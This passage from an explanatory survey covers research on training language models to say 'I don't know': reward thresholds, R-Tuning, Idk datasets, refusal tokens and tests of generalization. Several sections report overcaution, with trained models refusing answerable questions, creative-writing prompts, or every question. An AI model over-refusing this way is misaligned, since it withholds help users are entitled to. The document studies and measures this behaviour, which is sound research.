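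The B-and-C result is hard to explain as a general expression of uncertainty, because someone who doesn't know an answer has no reason to rule out A and D. The model had learned this response from its unfamiliar training examples, and the same process can presumably teach it to write "I don't know".

The other runs used TriviaQA. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than six of 12 sampled answers wrong. Two of the runs, described earlier, compared correct answers throughout with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions. A third used just as many "I don't know" targets but assigned them to questions at random:

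| Training targets | Familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Mostly correct answers | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for random questions | "I don't know" at a steady rate | "I don't know" at the same steady rate |

The random run is the most important control. The model had plenty of practice writing "I don't know" and could have reserved the phrase for questions it found difficult, but how often it abstained was unrelated to how familiar the question was.

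The loss should produce this result. If 40% of the targets are "I don't know" and they are assigned at random, the best prediction for any question is a 40% chance of "I don't know", because nothing in the question helps predict the label. Abstention came to depend on how familiar a question was only when the training labels also depended on it, so permission to abstain and a large number of examples aren't enough.

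Outlier exposure has an equivalent, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not report testing it on text. A developer could give the uniform target to randomly chosen movie reviews instead of Wikipedia sentences. An ideal learner would then become somewhat less confident about every review, but nothing in this training would make it less confident about a weather report in particular.

The TriviaQA pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer. Kang and colleagues note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which are common in practice.

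### How rewards set the threshold

Reinforcement learning has no target responses, so the model's default on unfamiliar questions is whichever behavior earns the highest average reward on them. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

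2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only if 5p − 3 is above zero, so p must exceed 60%. When abstaining earns −3, answering is never worse on average, since 5p − 3 is at least −3. A random guess among four letters has an expected reward of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Accordingly, on unfamiliar questions, the trained models increasingly guessed if they lost three points for abstaining and increasingly abstained if they lost nothing.

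More generally, suppose a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns c. Answering pays when

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| +1 | −100 | 0 | 99% |

The scheme with +1 and −1 comes from *TruthRL* (2025). *TIAR* (2026) points out that this scheme fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) treats the penalty as adjustable, and suggests 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. Developers can also adjust the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers significantly without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger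 models.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues used the −4 penalty to make an image classifier cautious without training it on outliers. They trained it to predict the reward for choosing each of ten classes and for abstaining. A random guess is right one time in ten, for an average reward of −3.5, while abstaining always earns 0. As they added noise to the test images, the predictions drifted toward those averages and the classifier abstained more often. An ordinary classifier drifted toward the label frequencies instead, which never favor abstaining.

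A model can have a confidence threshold that nobody set deliberately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B could abstain but had no instructions about how confident it should be before answering. It tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39% and abstain when it was below. By the formula, that threshold would suit a scoring scheme that awards one point for a correct answer and deducts about 0.63 points for a wrong one. The switch was gradual, so the model still answered a fair number of questions below the threshold and abstained on a fair number above it.

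The arithmetic describes the best policy for a given reward, but training may not find it. Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B directly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that set the threshold at a stated level. On TriviaQA, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%, depending on the version. But the model also answered far fewer questions, and results varied a lot between random seeds. The best of the four versions scored lower on average than a calibrated confidence filter applied to the model without this training.

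They identify one obstacle in the method itself. For each question, training compares several sampled responses and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. Under their scoring rule, raising the threshold lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount. If all the samples are answers, they still compare the same way, so a higher threshold can encourage abstaining only when some of the samples are abstentions. Kang and colleagues had dealt with this by starting from a model already fine-tuned to say "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA.

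### The two methods side by side

The papers make some of the connection between classifiers and language models themselves. Kang and colleagues compare the blind guess with the drift in networks without pretraining, and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's work on classifier confidence. They don't discuss outlier exposure. The match in this table is therefore an inference from the two training procedures:

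| | Outlier exposure | "I don't know" tuning on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Texts from the task, with their labels | Questions the pretrained model usually gets right, with their answers |
| Inputs that call for uncertainty | Texts from another source, such as Wikipedia | Questions from the same dataset that the model usually gets wrong |
| Target for those inputs | Equal probability for every class | The words "I don't know" |
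| Loss | Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution | Cross-entropy on each piece of the reply |
| What lowers the loss | Telling outliers from task data | Telling questions marked unfamiliar from the rest |
| Test | Outliers from ten other collections | New questions from the same dataset, sorted by familiarity |

Both methods add to the ordinary training data examples that the model should treat as unknown, and give them all the same target. The network can then lower its loss by using any feature that separates these examples from the ordinary ones, whether or not the developer intended it to.

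The two methods differ more in how they are tested than in how they are trained. Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data to isolate the effect of missing knowledge. Their results show that abstention can track how familiar a question is to the model within one set of trivia questions, but not whether it would do so for medical questions or questions with a false premise.

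### Where the analogy breaks

An unknown trivia question can read exactly like a known one, so the style differences that helped outlier exposure are mostly gone. If the wording doesn't separate the questions, the model needs some internal sign of whether it can recall the answer. Kang and colleagues suggest this sign could come from pretraining, which leaves useful associations between question and answer for familiar examples but largely not for unfamiliar ones.

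A test by Kamath and colleagues shows that a detector built for unfamiliar text may help little with questions that a passage doesn't answer but that look very similar to ones it does. They applied their calibrator to SQuAD 2.0, which adds such questions. Treating low scores as "unanswerable" gave 54.0% accuracy, against 48.9% for always giving the more common verdict. Training BERT on these unanswerable questions also didn't noticeably help it decide when to answer in new domains. They conclude that recognizing an unanswerable question is a very different task from knowing when to abstain on unfamiliar data.

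Because the right label for an unknown question depends on the model, the developer has to test the model on the questions first and then choose a cutoff. Under Kang and colleagues' rule, a question that Llama 2 answered correctly in five of 12 samples got the target "I don't know", while one with six correct samples kept its answer. This amounts to a threshold of 50%, although they don't describe it that way. In a reward scheme, the penalty for an error is explicit, whereas here it is implicit in how the examples were sorted.

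The two methods also differ in the form of their output. A uniform distribution is useful in a classifier because another program reads the probabilities and flags the input. A language model that gave equal probability to every possible next word would produce gibberish. "I don't know" is itself a response, which arguably makes it more like a reject class than like the uniform target. An operator who wants fewer false alarms from a classifier can change the threshold after training, but can't do this with a model that just writes "I don't know" unless they also read the probability it gave to those words.

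For longer responses, a flat "I don't know" is often the wrong target. A model asked for a biography may know a person's profession but not their birthplace, and should state the profession and leave out the birthplace. Writing such responses by hand for every model would take a lot of work. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. By the same arithmetic as before, a claim is worth including if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

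These scores came from a reward model, a second network trained to judge responses, and it also made blind guesses about unfamiliar statements. When all the unfamiliar statements in a reward model's training data were true, it tended to rate other unfamiliar statements as true. In the biography experiment, a reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, vastly overrated unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues then trained one on text from Llama 2, the model they were fine-tuning. Llama 2 mostly gets unfamiliar subjects wrong, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

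| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2 text | 64% | 80% |

The model now fell back on saying less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the ordinary fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the better rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vague but mostly right.

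Finally, a model can memorize "I don't know" as a string. If every abstention in the training data has the same wording, the words after the first become trivial to predict, and the model learns almost nothing except when to produce the first one. Developers can vary the phrasing. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), on making models forget selected information, lists about two dozen versions, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." Variety makes a single sentence harder to memorize, but it doesn't determine what triggers these responses. Some versions also make claims that the model can't check, since it has no list of what its training data contained.

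A language model could learn to abstain based on a feature of its training questions that merely correlates with not knowing the answer, just as Hendrycks and colleagues' image classifier memorized the noise in its outliers. The random-label run doesn't rule this out. It shows that abstention follows familiarity only if the labels do, but it doesn't show which feature the model used when they did. In a trivia dataset, the questions a model gets wrong probably mention more obscure people and places, so a rule such as "abstain when the name is rare" would produce much the same curve as real knowledge of the model's own limits.

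## Building the training data for "I don't know"

In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiments, models abstained more on unfamiliar questions only when the training labels also depended on familiarity. Developers therefore have to choose carefully which questions to label "I don't know". One approach uses questions that the provided text doesn't answer. Later methods test the model first and use the questions it gets wrong, so each model needs its own training set.

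### Unanswerable questions written by people

A system trained on SQuAD 1.1, where every passage contains the answer, can learn to pick the phrase that looks most likely without checking whether the passage answers the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, released SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to look like the answerable ones.

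If a passage gives the year a bridge opened but doesn't name its designer, no system can answer "Who designed the bridge?" from the passage, so the developers only have to label the question unanswerable once.

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that the best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 85.8% on the original dataset and 66.3% on the new one, where people scored 89.5%. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Earlier datasets also had some unanswerable questions, but mostly by accident.

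SQuAD 2.0 trains a system to check whether a passage contains an answer, which is of little use to a model answering from memory.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed a simple way to make the labels depend on the model:

1. Ask the pretrained model each training question once.
2. Compare its answer with the correct one.
3. Write a training text that contains the question, the correct answer and a query about whether the model is sure. End it with "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
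4. Fine-tune the model on these texts, with the usual loss on the answer and the statement of certainty.

The "unsure" texts still contain the correct answer, so the model learns to give an answer and then rate it, rather than to abstain. Once the model is in use, the system can hide answers for which the probability of "sure" is too low. Keeping the answers uses all the training data, but it also trains the model on facts it got wrong, which can encourage it to make things up.

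A variant replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "It is not known" or "There is much debate". Many of these phrases suit questions that have no known answer better than questions the model just can't answer. For example, a model trained this way replied that it was impossible to know where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he died in Paris.

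Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without checking any answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed the entropy

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer a. Entropy is zero if all ten agree and reaches ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. The most uncertain half of the questions got "I am unsure". This version is label-free only in its sorting, because the training texts still include the correct answers.

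Five invented questions show how the two methods can disagree. With so few questions, the "most uncertain half" here means the top two.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Single scored answer | Label from that answer | Entropy | Label from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris ×10 | Paris (right) | sure | 0 | sure |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot ×8, Jane Austen ×2 | Jane Austen (wrong) | unsure | 0.50 | sure |
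| Capital of Australia | Sydney ×9, Canberra ×1 | Sydney (wrong) | unsure | 0.33 | sure |
| Birth month of a minor engraver | March ×3, May ×3, June ×2, July ×2 | May (right) | sure | 1.37 | unsure |
| Maiden name of the engraver's mother | ten different names | a wrong name | unsure | 2.30 | unsure |

Labeling questions by a single answer is misleading for *Middlemarch*, where the model happened to answer wrong, and for the engraver's birth month, where it happened to guess right. Entropy corrects both labels but mislabels the Australia question, because a model that keeps making the same mistake has low entropy. The training text would then pair "Canberra" with "I am sure", although the model nearly always answers "Sydney". Marking the highest-entropy half of the questions as uncertain is also arbitrary, because the proportion doesn't depend on how much the model knows.

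The measured benefits of R-Tuning were uneven. Zhang and colleagues used average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, with test questions from the same domains as the training data, LLaMA-7B scored 93.6% after R-Tuning and 93.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU it scored 59.1% and 58.2%. The larger LLaMA-13B gained much more on MMLU, scoring 68.9% after R-Tuning and 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Sorting by entropy gave slightly better results than R-Tuning on ParaRel and mixed results on MMLU.

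R-Tuning reports the surprising result that learning uncertainty during training beat measuring it afterwards. On ParaRel, the entropy version of LLaMA-7B scored 94.4%, while an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 87.9% when its confidence was measured by agreement among ten answers. But the ordinary model scored 93.3% without that sampling, so most of the gap probably reflects a weakness of the agreement score.

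### Datasets of known and unknown questions

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. Of the five questions in the example, only the one about France would pass. For known questions, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers, so training added no new facts. For the rest, the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They called the result an "Idk" dataset.

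They compared supervised fine-tuning on these targets with several kinds of preference training. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same question and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For a known question, the better reply was a correct answer and the worse one was "I don't know". For an unknown question, the better reply was "I don't know" and the worse one was a wrong answer that the model had produced. These are the results on new TriviaQA questions, as shares of all questions:

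| Method | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt telling the model to admit ignorance | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

About 55% of the test questions counted as unknown, so a model that always abstained would have a total of 55%. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers to only 6.0% of all questions, but it abstained on another 19.2% whose answers it had known, which is over two fifths of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before fine-tuning. DPO recovered most of the lost answers, perhaps because it marks "I don't know" as the worse reply to a known question. Supervised training only provides the correct answer as a target.

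DPO doesn't always outperform supervised fine-tuning. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted the recipe for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They counted a question as known if at least seven of ten answers were right. Supervised fine-tuning reduced correct answers from 45.8% to 34.4% but raised correct abstentions from 1.8% to 32.7%. DPO raised correct answers to 51.9% but correct abstentions to only 5.5%. Correct answers and correct abstentions together came to 67.1% with supervised fine-tuning and 57.4% with DPO.

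Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on datasets built for two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. Abstentions on questions Llama 2 could answer rose from 19.2% of all questions to 27.7% and 36.4%, respectively. This fits the idea that labels should match the model, but those datasets also had more "I don't know" targets, which could also explain the rise.

As Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold for "known" toward ten out of ten, the trained model gave fewer correct answers but its total score improved. Some of that improvement may come from the scoring, because a stricter threshold marks more questions as unknown, so more abstentions can count as correct.

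### Setting the abstention rate after training

In most of these recipes, the threshold is built into the labels. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets for all ten thresholds and put a confidence level before each question, so that an operator can change the level in the prompt. The total score was 75.9%, close to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

A developer can also add an "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes methods whose training objective moves probability to such a token when the model is uncertain. For example, the objective might put 60% of the target probability on "Canberra" and 40% on the new token, instead of all of it on "Canberra". In effect, this adds a reject class to the model's next-word predictions.

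In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) started every training reply with a special token, "refuse" for refusals and "respond" for all other replies. The model therefore makes a two-way classification before it writes any words, and the probability of the refuse token can serve as a score. The system inserts the refuse token whenever that probability is above a threshold the operator chooses. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model explains that H. G. Wells wrote it, but with a high threshold it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

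Jain and colleagues included harmful requests in their training data, so their refusals cover more than abstention. They also tried separate tokens for five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold for two of these kinds raised their refusal rates by five and eight percentage points, while refusals of acceptable requests barely changed (11.6% to 11.9%). In a model with one refuse token for everything, the same threshold raised refusals of acceptable requests from 13.3% to 22.8%.

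The token doesn't fully determine the reply. In one test, the model produced the respond token 323 times and refused anyway in 46 of those cases.

### Lucky guesses and contradictory labels

Every recipe that starts by testing the model has to infer what it knows from a few answers. A single answer, right or wrong, doesn't prove whether the model knows the fact. An and colleagues point out that a model can also know the fact but fail the automatic check because of how its answer is formatted.

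Lucky guesses are especially common on multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B got 26.8% of R-Tuning's MMLU test questions right, and guessing at random among four options would give 25%. If the training questions were similar, the model probably got most of the questions in the "sure" group right by luck.

After training with the stock phrases, the same model answered only 9.6% of the test questions. It got 46.4% of those right, or about 4% of the whole test, compared with 33.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The published figures suggest that this much refusal was mostly justified, because the original model had been right on about 25% of the declined questions, no better than chance.

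Noisy labels can also contradict each other. Two questions about equally obscure painters may have almost the same representation inside the model, but by chance one gets an answer as its target and the other gets "I don't know". An and colleagues found a large overlap between the representations of known and unknown questions, which they call the "gray zone".

Contradictory labels can lead to over-refusal. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and 60% of them have "I don't know" as their target. As with Kang and colleagues' randomly assigned labels, the model learns to assign that reply a probability of about 60% for every question in the group. But many systems always choose the most probable continuation, so the model would abstain on the whole group, including the 40% it had answered correctly.

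An and colleagues tried to reduce the contradictions by discarding unclear examples. They fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal representations to separate known from unknown questions, and kept only the 25% of examples farthest from the dividing line. On TriviaQA, a combined score for answering and abstaining rose from 74.4% with R-Tuning to 77.1% for Llama 3 8B, and from 75.0% to 77.6% for Qwen3 8B. The classifier also supplied the labels, so filtering wasn't the only difference from R-Tuning. With the classifier's labels but no filtering, the scores were 75.7% for Llama and 73.3% for Qwen.

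Cleaner labels helped only slightly. Users will still ask questions near the boundary, and the filtered training set contains few examples of them.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal can also come from training on longer replies. *Stick to What You Know* tested Recall Rewrite, which edits ordinary training replies to fit what a model can recall. For each factual claim in a reply, another language model writes five questions, and the model to be fine-tuned answers each one twice. If its answers don't support the claim consistently enough, the method removes the claim. If too little is left, it replaces the whole reply with a refusal.

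The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on the edited replies and asked for biographies of 500 people. These are the results:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims that were supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Factuality score | 34.1% | 76.4% |

The factuality score counts each refusal as fully accurate, so the 252 refusals contribute about 50 points to the 76.4%. Most refusals were about people for whom the ordinary model had invented facts, so they weren't simply mistakes. Still, users received only half as many true statements.

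Other tests gave clearer signs of over-refusal. On a set of questions, half of which contained invented concepts, the published precision and recall imply that the model's refusal rate on answerable questions rose from about 24% to 47%. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of the 30 were creative-writing tasks, for which "I don't know" makes little sense.

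How often a model refuses depends on the other replies in its training data as well as the number of refusals. In a further experiment, the researchers kept 302 refusals and 1,777 other replies and changed only which factual claims the other replies contained. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when it could recall all of these claims, 13 when it could recall half, and 4 when it could recall none. Examples that teach a model to state facts it doesn't know can apparently cancel out examples of admitting ignorance.

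Over-refusal can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied models that look up passages before they answer. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B questions it could answer from memory, with either no passages or ten irrelevant ones. The figures are the share of these questions on which it abstained:

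| Training | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning with irrelevant passages in the prompts | 3.9% | 27.0% |

Irrelevant passages made even the original model abstain on questions it could answer, and R-Tuning nearly doubled the rate. Including such passages in training helped (last row), with answers as targets for known questions and "I don't know" for the rest. But when one of the ten passages contained the answer, the model trained this way still abstained on 17.1% of the questions it knew, whereas the original never did.

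Adding questions that resemble the refused ones but have answers can also reduce over-refusal. Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, or questions whose answers depended on an unstated date. After training on about 2,000 such refusals, the model also refused about 15% of ordinary TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented the increase. Without them, none of the other training examples looked much like the refused questions, so the model could lower its loss by refusing more freely.

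### The share of unanswerable questions

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the share of unanswerable questions used in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which they had first fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. The questions came from TimeQA, a dataset of questions about passages in which the right answer depends on the date. In an unanswerable question, the passage might list a politician's posts but not cover the year asked about.

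| Unanswerable share in training | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions refused | Exactly correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% (original) | 123 of 322 | 228 of 2,544 | 43.4% |
| 50% | 322 of 322 | 2,544 of 2,544 | 11.2% |

When half the training questions were unanswerable, the model learned to abstain every time. The 11.2% is the share of test questions that had no answer.

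The model trained on the original data abstained on 351 of the 2,866 test questions, or 12.2%, which is very close to the share of unanswerable questions in its training data. Only about a third of those abstentions were correct. The researchers conclude that the model largely ignored abstention, which is a little too strong, because it abstained at roughly the right rate but often on the wrong questions.

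The rewards help explain the collapse. A correct abstention earned 1 point, an exactly correct answer earned 2, and abstaining on an answerable question earned nothing. When half the questions were unanswerable, a model that always abstained averaged 0.5 points per question. Ignoring partial credit, a model that always answered would have to get half of the answerable questions right to match that. When only 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, always abstaining averaged 0.12 points, which a model that always answered could match by getting about 7% of the answerable questions right. The model trained on the original data got about 44% of answerable questions right on the test, so on the balanced data, always abstaining was competitive with answering and much easier to learn.

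A 50% share of "I don't know" examples doesn't always make a model abstain on every question. By Cheng and colleagues' strict standard, about 55% of TriviaQA test questions were unknown, yet a model given supervised training on labels made the same way still answered many questions. The TimeQA comparison also changed the size of the training set, because the researchers balanced the data by discarding answerable questions, which left about a quarter of the original set.

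A low score on the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports for commercial models doesn't rule out over-refusal, because a model that always abstained would never give a wrong answer and would score 0%. The rate also doesn't show whether a low score comes from "I don't know" tuning, different rewards during training or something else.

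## Does the learned abstention carry over to new questions?

Users of a general-purpose assistant ask about things that no training set covers. A developer who teaches a model to say "I don't know" about obscure trivia wants it to do the same for tax law or for a question with a false premise. But most of the "I don't know" results so far came from test questions that closely resembled the training questions.

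New questions can differ in topic, such as law instead of geography, or in format, such as multiple choice instead of open questions. They can also differ in the ground of unanswerability. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and found six main grounds. The examples here are invented:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
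| Nobody knows the answer | How many grains of sand are there on Mars? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| The answer depends on personal opinion | Is jazz better than opera? |
| The situation lacks a detail | A dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should it get? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | What is the capital of Georgia? |

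The list of six grounds leaves out questions that have an answer the particular model lacks. Most unknown questions are of this kind, and most "I don't know" training sets contain them. Even a perfect score on all six grounds therefore wouldn't show that a model can detect which answers it lacks.

Two rates describe how well a model abstains. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are for unanswerable questions. If a test contains only unanswerable questions, precision is always 100%, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A useful test therefore also needs answerable questions of the same kind, to serve as controls.

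### Early tests

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested models trained on SQuAD 2.0 with simple questions about events in other texts. Performance dropped considerably, and the models failed even on easy cases, where the passage contained nothing of the type the question asked for. An example is a "when" question about a passage with no dates.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to estimate from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. This estimate, called P(IK) for the probability that "I know", partly carried over to new kinds of task but was poorly calibrated there, so models that predicted 70% were not reliably right 70% of the time. Terven and colleagues later saw the same problem when they moved their trained confidence model from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

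### New topics

R-Tuning, which trains a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, comes with a stronger claim. Zhang and colleagues call the learned ability a "meta-skill" that generalizes to other tasks. To test it, they split two datasets by subject, trained on half of the subjects and tested on the other half. These are the average precision scores on the unfamiliar subjects, compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

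| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4% | 68.4% | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6% | 78.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3% | 64.1% | 77.4% | 67.4% |

R-Tuning scored higher in four of the six comparisons, but only the largest model, LLaMA-13B, gained much. Part of its 13-point gain on ParaRel reflects a weak baseline, because the ordinary LLaMA-13B scored 14 points below the smaller LLaMA-7B.

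Average precision is also an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. If a model ranks its answers at random, its average precision roughly equals its accuracy, so the score can rise simply because the model answers more questions correctly.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture. R-Tuning again had a higher average precision than the baselines. This supports the claim that the ability carries over to new questions, at least when the training data is varied. But HaluEval's questions, like the training questions, are factual and have known answers, so the experiment didn't test a different kind of question.

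### Training on a single problem

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) report much larger gains from training on a single arithmetic problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not before it. The models are from the Qwen3 family and write out their reasoning before answering.

The method uses two copies of the same model:

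1. One copy receives only the payphone problem and writes 32 responses.
2. A frozen copy also receives an instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it is not.
3. At each position in the responses, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token.
4. A training update moves the first copy's probabilities toward those of the frozen copy.

After ten rounds, the first copy behaves more as if it had received the instruction. The loss is the average, over all positions, of

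Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the first copy's probability for token v and q(v) is the frozen copy's. Suppose the next token either begins an invented price or begins a statement that the price is missing. If the first copy gives these 90% and 10%, and the frozen copy gives them 20% and 80%, the loss at that position is about 1.15. If the copies agree, it is zero. Nothing in the training data labels the problem unanswerable.

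Li and Gu tested the models on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions about mathematics, history and graduate-level science. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which had no instruction during the test except in the second row:

| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| None, with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% |
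| 1,120 problems, some answerable | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Payphone problem with the missing price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% |
| An answerable problem about picking apples | 60.9% | 90.3% |
| An answerable algebra problem | 50.0% | 91.8% |
| One short question without numbers (average of five) | 76.7% | 85.5% |

The two payphone problems differ only in whether they state the price, and restoring the price removed the whole gain. The gain therefore depended on the missing information, not on the arithmetic or the mention of a payphone. The results from the five short questions support this. Those questions contain no mathematics (one asks which option someone chose under an unstated rule), but training on them still made the model much better at abstaining on mathematics problems.

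The apple problem, which Li and Gu describe as a failed control, is a partial exception. Training on it raised abstention by 14 points even though the problem had no missing information. Some of the improvement can apparently come from imitating the instructed copy on any problem.

Training on one problem can have such a large effect because the model could often identify missing information beforehand. Of its 404 reasoning traces on unanswerable questions, 316 explicitly identified the gap, but 135 of those (43%) still ended in an unsupported answer. After training, only 16 of 356 such traces did (4.5%). *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. The payphone problem seems to have taught the model to abstain when it identifies a gap, which it could often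 do already.

The test questions covered a wide range of topics, but nearly all the unanswerable ones were unanswerable because information was missing. Of these 404 questions, 192 are mathematics problems with a missing premise. Another 173 come from the mathematics and science parts of AbstentionBench, where Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. The other 39 are history questions from the same benchmark, probably made in the same way. The results are therefore strong evidence that abstention transfers between topics when information is missing, but they provide little evidence about questions with false premises or questions about facts the model never learned.

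Li and Gu acknowledge that their method needs a model that already abstains to some extent when instructed to, so it can't correct a false belief if the model shows no sign of uncertainty about it. They also found that further training gradually increased abstention on difficult science questions that did have answers. They think this happens because a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a missing premise.

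### New datasets with the same task

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, kept both the ground and the wording of the task fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. The training data was 2,000 examples from one of four datasets, half of them unanswerable. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The figures are the share of correct judgments, and guessing would give 50%:

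| Training data | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue, curated | MuSiQue, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 87.0% | 58.9% | 53.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.2% | 75.6% | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| RepLiQA | 69.4% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 56.5% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 67.7% | 67.4% | 94.2% | 56.9% |
| MuSiQue, full | 82.9% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 81.6% |

The fine-tuned models averaged 91% on new examples from the training dataset. On the other datasets they averaged 69%, slightly below the original model's 71% before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues found much the same in Mistral 7B and two smaller Qwen models, where fine-tuning on another dataset changed the average by no more than three points.

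The average combines gains and losses. Training on another dataset always improved results on MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts and the original model was barely better than guessing. It always worsened results on SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, where the original model was already good. For example, the model trained on RepLiQA was almost perfect on RepLiQA but 16 points worse than the original model on SQuAD 2.0, so it had probably learned something specific to RepLiQA.

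Zhou and colleagues, who trained Qwen 2.5 models on the passages and dated questions of TimeQA, also tested them on SQuAD 2.0. Both datasets contain questions that the passage doesn't answer, but SQuAD's questions don't depend on dates. The published counts for its 1,531 unanswerable questions give these rates:

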